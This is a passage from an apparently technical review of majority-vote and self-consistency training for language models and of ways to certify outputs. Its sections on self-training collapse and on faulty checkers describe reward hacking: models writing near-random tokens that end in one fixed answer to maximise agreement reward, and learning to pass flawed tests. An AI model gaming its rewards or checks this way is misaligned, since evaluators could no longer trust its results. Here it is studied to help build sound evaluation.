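| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
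|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than a vote over 64 samples from the original model. On MATH-500, the method did almost as well as training on the correct answers to the same problems. The gains were much smaller on GPQA, where wrong answers tend to be the same.

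If a model's most common answer is usually right, a majority vote is more accurate than a single sample, so rewarding the majority answer mostly pushes the model in the right direction. Zuo and colleagues found that most rewards can be correct even when most majority answers are wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as the true answers would have produced. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten replies give 30 twice, 12 once, and seven other numbers once each. Rewarding the majority answer, 30, gives the wrong reward to the two replies of 30 and the one reply of 12, but the other seven replies correctly earn 0.

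The 92% makes the method look better than it is. In this example, only the answer 30 earns a reward, so training makes the model more likely to give it and less likely to give 12. Most of the improvement must come from questions whose majority answer is right, and from habits that help with many questions.

One such habit may be finishing within the token limit. Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest level of MATH-500, with replies limited to 3,072 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, and its average reply shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model had done worse on these problems than on mid-level ones, where it scored 36.3%. Many of its early failures were therefore probably replies that ran on without giving a usable answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

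### How training sharpens the distribution

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan worked out what this reward does to a model's distribution over answers. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. For one question with a fixed majority answer, the best trade-off multiplies the probability of every reply that gives this answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability $p$, it now has

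$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

and all other answers shrink by a common factor. The result is the same whether the majority answer is true or false.

With $\beta = 1/3$, a true answer with probability 0.90 rises to 0.994, and a false one with probability 0.50 rises to 0.953. The effect on ten samples is dramatic:

| | All ten give the true mode | All ten give the false mode | Likelihood ratio |
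|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.349 | 0.001 | 357 |
| After training | 0.946 | 0.615 | 1.5 |

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a similar reward, based on the leading answer's margin over the runner-up. The accuracy of a vote over 100 samples on MATH-500 rose from 62.2% to 85.6%. By this formula alone, a vote over many samples could not become more accurate, because the mode is the same before and after training. But the formula treats each question separately, while all questions share the same parameters, so training on some can change the answers to others.

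After training, the models also needed fewer samples to certify the mode, their most likely answer. At an error level of 10%, the stopping rule needed about 67 samples per problem instead of 75. The same formula implies that training also makes the mode easier to certify when it is false.

Using a model's own signals to choose an answer can work better than training on them. In *Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Otth, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to make its own opening words more probable. Its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 47.3% to 48.5%. The untrained model reached 50.1% by continuing the most probable of 16 openings, and 51.1% by taking a vote over eight full answers.

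### Self-training that collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At first, its accuracy rose about as fast as it did with correct answers as labels, and it roughly doubled at its peak. But when the model was trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

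The reward jumped at about the same moment. The model had started writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that gives every question the same answer always agrees with itself. Its agreement is then equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it provides no evidence that the answer is true.

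When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training soon stopped changing the model, because replies earn the same reward when they all agree. But agreement no longer helped distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Three remedies worked in the experiments. The first was to stop training near the peak, which could be found by checking the model against known answers to 1% of the problems. The second was to take the labels from the original model and keep them fixed. The third was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, identified by how strongly the original model's samples agreed. The success of the third remedy suggests that agreement was informative before the model was trained to produce it.

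Later methods try other safeguards. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes part of its reward from a different view of the same data. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check the votes, because a popular false answer otherwise gains votes each round. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when the majority is strong. This should help when errors are scattered, but not when the model repeats the same false answer. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that there was still no formal account of when majority labels are reliable.

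### Gains from meaningless rewards

A rise in accuracy after training on agreement does not by itself show that agreement supplied information about the truth. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, with increasingly poor rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
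| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about any answer, so the model must already have had the ability that produced the 21.4-point gain. On this model and test, a large gain is almost as likely with a meaningless reward as with a good one, so it is weak evidence that the reward favored true answers.

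The effect depended on the model. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from meaningless rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on ten models and found that it consistently helped Qwen models but often did not help others. Zuo and colleagues did report gains for Llama and Mistral models, so the evidence on non-Qwen models conflicts.

Part of the gain came from the model reasoning in code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used computer code in about 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with meaningless rewards, the share with code exceeded 90%. But if each kind of solution had stayed as accurate as before, even a rise to 100% would have lifted overall accuracy only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, or about half of what the coin toss produced.

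Researchers disagree about what explains the rest. Shao and colleagues argue that the training algorithm favours whatever the model already tends to do, because it limits how far one update can change a probability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, gives two other possible explanations. One is that the model memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, the rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, which also fits memorisation. The other explanation is that the effect may depend on how strong the model is, since some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

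A later paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with random rewards. When the prompt also contained the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Memorised test questions cannot easily explain this increase. Without the instruction, the result was very different.

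Some reported gains may also reflect starting scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. A model that scores badly because of an unsuitable prompt can improve a lot just by learning the expected format.

Meaningless rewards can raise agreement as well as accuracy. Chen et al. (2026) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that, under such rewards, the algorithm's limit on updates makes outputs more confident and more deterministic. Training can therefore make a model more consistent even when it contains no information about the truth.

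### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen and colleagues proposed in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for coherence across many questions instead of agreement on one. It takes a set of unlabelled statements $x_i$, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for labels $y_i$ (true or false) that maximize

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) \;-\; I(D)$$

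Here $D$ is the labelled set and $P$ is the model's probability for one label given all the others. This part of the score, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The search starts by labeling about eight statements at random. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

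Labelling every statement "true" would make the labels very easy to predict, and the count of contradictions is meant to prevent this. Removing the count made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but when the model had to choose the better of two replies, the search almost always gave every pair the same label.

Wen and colleagues compared the method with training on correct or human labels:

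| Task | Accuracy with given labels | With the method's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematics solutions | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Judging answers on common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
| Identifying the sex of a blog's author | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

The result on misconceptions is the most striking, because popular falsehoods could also have formed a coherent set. The advantage over human labels means less than it seems, because each human training label came from one person, while the test measured agreement with the majority of four people. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Another Anthropic model scored it the same on average as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, with higher scores on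 chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and coding.

The method can only find concepts that are already salient to the model, which is why it failed to discover a preference for poems about the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this limit, in which coherence is a preference for labels that are simple to describe given what the model has already learned. This preference helps if truth is the simplest pattern in the data and misleads otherwise.

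*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* is the closest test from 2026. It tested several probes and a related method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two mathematics solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five from extra punctuation. The methods were about as confident about political opinions, which had no correct label, as about mathematics.

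According to the study, such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with. A high coherence score would not reveal the problem, because the labels were selected to make that score high.

### Rewards for right answers and passed tests

Developers also reward models for reaching a known final answer or for writing programs that pass tests. These rewards provide information about the truth, but only about what the check covers. A correct answer gets the full reward even if the reasoning is invalid, and a program gets it even if it works only on the tested inputs.

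Suppose a model writes 100 programs. All 60 correct programs pass their tests, and so do four of the 40 wrong ones. Correct programs are therefore 10 times as likely to pass as wrong ones (a likelihood ratio of 10), and 94% of passing programs are correct. After training on such tests, the model writes another 100 programs. All 75 correct programs pass, but so do 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1.25, and only 79% of passing programs are correct. Training has made the model more likely to write a correct program, but it has also made a pass weaker evidence that a program is correct.

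According to *Checking the Checkers*, how much a model learns to exploit a faulty checker depends on the pattern of the checker's mistakes and on whether the model can already produce outputs that exploit them. In one experiment it describes, Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit a faulty check even after the researchers had primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. Training on user ratings carries a similar risk, since it can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

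There is also evidence that rewards for right answers narrow what a model produces. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that gave models many attempts at each question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, the original models solved as many questions as the trained ones, or even more. Training had apparently made common right answers more common without adding new ones, and had sometimes lost rare ones. (Training is not the only cause of narrowing, since Althoubi's collision index also rose with reasoning switched on.)

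### What an evaluator needs to know

Before treating agreement as evidence, an evaluator should check whether the developer rewarded agreement or something close to it, such as the model's own confidence. If the model passed a test, the evaluator should check whether it was trained on that test or on others with the same gaps. If its accuracy rose, the evaluator should check whether the benchmark is older than the model and whether a random reward would have produced a similar gain.

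A likelihood ratio measured on an earlier version of a model may no longer hold after further training, and the training records may not show the change. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that several kinds of failure can stay hidden while the model's internal reward keeps rising, and calls for evidence that remains independent of the training process.

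If the historian's model had been trained at length on its own majority answers, her twenty answers of 1964 might be little better evidence than one. A newspaper report of the last train would be as good evidence as before, because the training could not have affected it.

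## What can certify an output

Two main methods supply the facts that self-consistency and downstream success leave out. One is to measure how often a model is wrong on questions with known answers and to expect a similar error rate on similar questions. The other is to check the output itself, as a computer can do with some mathematical proofs.

### Calibrating agreement on known answers

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement among a model's answers to decide when it should decline to answer. The model answers once at temperature 0 and ten more times at temperature 0.9, and the score is the number of those ten answers that match the first. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and otherwise abstains.

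Setting the threshold takes $n$ questions with known answers. Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of these questions that the system would answer wrongly, where an abstention does not count as an error. For a tolerance $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Suppose the historian knows the closing years of 99 other stations and sets the tolerance at 5%. She puts all 99 questions to the model and counts:

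| Matches required (out of ten) | Answers given | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 25 |
| 6 | 84 | 12 |
| 8 | 70 | 7 |
| 9 | 60 | 4 |
| 10 | 46 | 2 |

The condition requires the number of wrong answers plus one, divided by 100, to be at most 0.05. That allows four wrong answers, so the threshold is nine.

The extra one allows for the new question. Even if the model gets the new question wrong, at most five of the 100 questions have wrong answers at this threshold. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally probable, the new question is no more likely than any other to be one of those five. The chance that the system answers it wrongly is therefore at most 5%.

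The bound is valid because of the known answers, not because the outputs agree. A random score would give an equally valid bound, but the system would have to abstain more often than it does when it scores by agreement.

The bound covers the chance, over all questions asked, that the system gives a wrong answer. The error rate among the answers it gives can be higher. In the historian's table it is 4 out of 60, or 6.7%. The gap can be much larger if the system often abstains. In a test on TriviaQA with Google's Gemini Pro, with a tolerance of 10% and 800 known answers, one version of the method answered 7.1% of all questions wrongly, which is within the tolerance. But it answered only 34.7% of the questions, so about 20% of its answers were wrong. A version that used the plain count of matches abstained on every question, which happens when even the highest score leaves too many wrong answers.

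Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied a similar method to longer text. They split each GPT-4 output into separate claims, counted how many of five further samples contained each claim, and removed the claims with low counts. For each output that they had labelled by hand, they found the lowest threshold from which only true claims remained. With $n$ labelled outputs, the method then uses the threshold at position

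$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. With 49 labelled outputs and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is the 40th. A new output also has a lowest safe threshold, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 40th is 80%, and in that case every remaining claim is true.

On short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of outputs without any false claim from under a third to about 80%. The 80% is an average over possible sets of labelled outputs. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 labelled outputs at random, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the result varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a user with one small set could easily end up with 70%.

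### The error rate among accepted answers

People who see only the answers a system accepts usually want to know what share of them are wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines this error rate as the expected number of wrong accepted answers divided by the expected number of accepted answers.

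This rate is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose all four wrong answers in the historian's group of 60 had ten matches. Raising the threshold from nine to ten would then remove 14 right answers and no wrong ones, and the error rate would rise from 6.7% to 8.7%. Wang and colleagues constructed an exact example in which an earlier calibration rule exceeds its target error rate for a similar reason. Their method starts from a threshold already shown to be safe on separate labelled data, and allows only slight loosening based on the calibration data. It accepts few additional answers when the starting threshold is barely safe.

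*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a more direct method, which counts the accepted answers and the errors among them at each threshold, then computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The method picks the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target. If the historian had fixed her threshold at nine in advance, her 4 errors in 60 answers would give a 95% upper bound of about 15%, more than twice the observed rate.

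Certifying with 95% confidence that at most 5% of unanimous answers are false requires checking a random sample of at least 59 of them, and a sample of 59 is enough only if every answer in it is right. If a share $p$ of unanimous answers is false, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of $m$ is $(1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.05$, this first falls below 5% at $m = 59$.

Trying more thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to allow for this when choosing among 125 combinations of thresholds. The first divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by 125, so each combination gets 0.04%. The second chooses a combination on one set of labelled problems and tests it once on another set. With the same 151 calibration problems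 and a target error rate of 15%, the second method issued a certificate in 12 of 20 random splits of the data, and the first issued none.

The labels also have to be right. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) requires users to choose the rule for marking answers before calibration and keep it afterwards. That rule can be a large source of error. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues marked 100 long answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones, one common measure mislabeled 45 and another mislabeled 13. A language model that compared their meanings mislabeled four.

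### A certificate that allows for tuning

Besides tuning a threshold, developers try different prompts, temperatures, numbers of samples and stopping rules, and keep whatever scores best. The best score is usually partly due to luck, and an ordinary confidence bound doesn't account for this.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* measured the effect with 25 such set-ups for gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K. In each of 3,000 random splits, it selected the set-up with the fewest errors on 150 problems and computed a standard 95% upper bound on its error rate. The error rate on the remaining problems exceeded the bound in 22.5% of splits, although a 95% bound should fail in only about 5%. For set-ups fixed in advance, the bound failed about as often as it should.

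The certificate that the work proposes requires one commitment. Before looking at any calibration data, the developer spreads weights that add up to 1 over all the recipes. These weights form the prior $P$. The final choice is a distribution $Q$ over recipes, which may put all its weight on one of them. Let $\hat L_n(Q)$ be the error rate on the $n$ labelled problems so far and $L(Q)$ the true error rate on problems of this kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $n$ and every $Q$ at once,

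$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_n(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\big(2\sqrt{n}\,n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{n}$$

The left side measures how far the observed error rate is from the true one:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat q\,\|\,q) = \hat q \log\frac{\hat q}{q} + (1-\hat q)\log\frac{1-\hat q}{1-q}$$

The true error rate can't be far above the observed one, and the allowed gap shrinks as the number of labelled problems grows. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ widens the gap to account for choosing a recipe after seeing the data. It equals $\log M$ when a single recipe is chosen from $M$ equally weighted ones. The other term widens the gap so that the bound still holds if we stop collecting labels at any moment.

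In the main example, the developer uses 659 labelled GSM8K problems to choose among votes over one, three, five and nine samples from gpt-4.1-mini. The developer chose the vote over five, which had an error rate of 3.9%. With $M = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side of the inequality is $(1.39 + 19.92)/659 \approx 0.032$, and the largest true error rate that satisfies it is 10.9%. On the other half of GSM8K, the vote over five was wrong 3.9% of the time, so the certificate was valid but nearly three times the measured error rate. Much of the excess arises because the bound must hold whenever the developer stops sampling. A similar bound for a sample size fixed in advance gives 6.6%.

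Comparing more recipes adds little to the cost, because the price grows only with the logarithm of their number. Certifying a low error rate is expensive, however. These are the numbers of labelled problems needed for a certificate no more than twice the true error rate, with four recipes:

| True error rate | Labelled problems needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8,917 |
| 2% | 4,076 |
| 5% | 1,387 |
| 10% | 571 |
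| 20% | 201 |

### An average over similar questions

These certificates apply to a procedure and a class of questions, and the error rate can vary greatly within that class. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers, 900 about well-known stations and 100 about village stations. If 1% of the first group and 41% of the second are false, the overall error rate is 5%. A certificate for that overall rate would be correct, but someone who asks only about village stations would get false answers about 41% of the time. Bounding the error rate for village stations requires labeled answers about those stations.

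The bounds also assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. The historian can calibrate only on stations whose closing years she can find, and those are probably the ones that more websites describe. A model is likely to know them better than a station whose records burned. If so, her 99 stations are not exchangeable with the one she is asking about, and the 5% bound doesn't apply to it. She could make the comparison fairer by choosing obscure stations, but she would need the missing records to test whether it was fair enough.

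A new model version, prompt or marking rule changes the procedure, so the old certificate no longer covers it. Calibrating agreement requires known correct answers, so people who use agreement because they have few such answers face the same shortage when they try to calibrate it.

### Can a program learn to detect falsehoods without examples of them?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector could achieve with unlimited time and computing power. Their setup has a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. The detector knows the list but not which world is actual. It sees the actual world's true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is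 always right about whether the language model produces any falsehoods.

They proved that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from the same examples. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had already shown that this is impossible for most collections of worlds.

A simple case shows why. Take an endless list of statements. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first $m$ are true, for some number $m$. The language model produces all of them. After the detector has seen the first ten statements, the rest might be true or false. If it concludes that the model is truthful, it will be wrong if only ten are true. If it waits for further examples and sees only repeats of the first ten, it must eventually conclude that the model produces falsehoods, and then the eleventh statement may appear. An adversary can keep it changing its mind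 forever. (The paper's own illustration uses worlds that consist of the multiples of some number. Detection is actually possible there, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually reveals the number.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector sees every possible statement labelled true or false. The detector only has to check whether the model produces any statement labelled false. If the model does, the detector will eventually come across one.

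Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled falsehoods are essential for reliable detection. The theorem supports this only for a very demanding kind of detection. It doesn't rule out detectors that are usually right about single answers, as several agreement-based methods already are. The positive result is also weaker than a certificate, because there is no way to tell when the detector has received enough examples. It also relies on a complete list of labelled statements, which nobody has and which would already contain every answer. The theoretical model also assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that the language model produces statements without prompts.

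### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, one can sometimes certify a single output. Suppose a model writes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A computer could check every step, even if the proof ran to millions of lines, more than any mathematician could read.

When a language model writes a proof in Lean, a small program at Lean's core checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the program works correctly and the axioms hold, the formal statement is true. The result would be the same if a person or a random generator had produced the text, so the check doesn't require a set of labelled questions or any knowledge of how reliable the model is, whether it would give the same proof twice or how its developer trained it.

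What remains is whether the formal statement says what people mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers $s$ with a real part above 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all other complex numbers except 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that if $\zeta(s) = 0$ and $s$ is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is ½. Suppose someone formalised this only for the region where the sum defining $\zeta(s)$ converges. The formal statement would then be true only because the function has no zeros there. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not establish the Riemann hypothesis.

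People have to rule out such mistakes by reading the statement and the definitions behind it, and by checking that the proof adds no axioms of its own. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short, mathematicians have known exactly what it means since the 19th century, and nobody has to read the proof itself.

The risk is much greater when a model writes the formal statement too and nobody reads it. Bourigault and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translate answers to 378 MATH-500 problems into Lean, and a program then searched for proofs. It proved at least one answer for 28% of the problems. From a manual audit, they estimate that only about 43% of the proved statements expressed what the problem asked. For a problem whose answer was 129, one proved statement said merely that there is a number greater than 125 that equals 129. Others said that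 a number equals itself. For 8% of the problems, Lean accepted a proof attached to a wrong answer. (The audit covered only 45 examples, and one person did it.)

Missing proofs were not good evidence of error either. A proof search can fail because the translation into Lean is faulty, a needed theorem is missing from Lean's library, or time runs out. Using Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialised in formal proofs, raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28% to 79%. The system then accepted about half of all answers and could usually certify an error rate below 15% among them; 98% of the accepted answers were right. As in the earlier methods, the certificate came from labelled problems, because the proofs alone did not show that the translations were faithful.

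### Tests and sources

A Lean proof about a program can cover every possible input, while a test suite covers only the inputs that someone tried. This is why about a fifth of the passing patches in the SWE-bench study failed stricter tests. But tests can still bound a program's failure rate if someone draws the inputs at random from those the program will receive in use. By the same arithmetic as before, a program that gives the right result on 59 random inputs fails on at most 5% of such inputs, with 95% confidence. Unlike the certificates for a class of questions, this bound applies to an individual program. It requires someone to know the right result for each input, and it gives little information about rare inputs, which may matter most.

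Neither formal proof nor testing can establish when a station closed, because no axioms or test inputs determine the date. The direct way to check most factual claims is to look at a source.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what was meant |
| Tests on chosen inputs | The program is right on those inputs | All other inputs |
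| Tests on random inputs | A bound on how often the program fails | Rare inputs and changes in use |
| Reading the source | The source makes the claim | Whether the source is right |

If the model cites a 1964 newspaper, the historian can find the page and confirm that it reports the last train. This shows that the citation is genuine, but the report could still be wrong, so the reasoning about witnesses applies to the newspaper. The paper might have announced a closure that the railway later postponed. A timetable from the following year would be a good second source, because it would probably not contain the same mistake.

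### Using and reporting agreement

Agreement among samples can help a system decide how much computation to use on a question, even though it doesn't certify the answer. In the experiments of *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, a rule for Qwen2.5-7B stopped sampling once an answer led by three votes, or after nine samples. On the held-out GSM8K problems, the rule was as accurate as a vote over 17 samples and used 21% of the tokens. A system can also pass questions on which the samples disagree to a stronger model or a person.

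Agreement also helps reviewers choose which answers to check. In the financial data of Zhang and colleagues, inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as consistent ones, so a reviewer who wants to correct as many errors as possible should start with the inconsistent answers. But reviewers should also check a random sample of the consistent answers, because only that sample can bound the error rate among the answers that nobody will review.

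Zhang and colleagues recommend such a labelled sample before anyone relies on a consistency filter in a new field. They also propose that evaluators report three figures with the consistency score: the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that pass the filter, and the share of those passing errors in which every variant of the question gets the same wrong answer. The last figure was 77.7% in their data, so a stricter threshold or more samples of the same kind would not have exposed most of the errors that passed.

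A reader needs a few more facts to judge the first of those figures:

- the number of labelled answers behind it and an upper confidence bound;
- the share of questions on which the system abstained;
- where the labelled questions came from, and how they differ from the questions in actual use;
- how many prompts, thresholds and other settings the developers tried, and whether they chose among them on the same labels;
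- the exact model version and the rule for marking answers.
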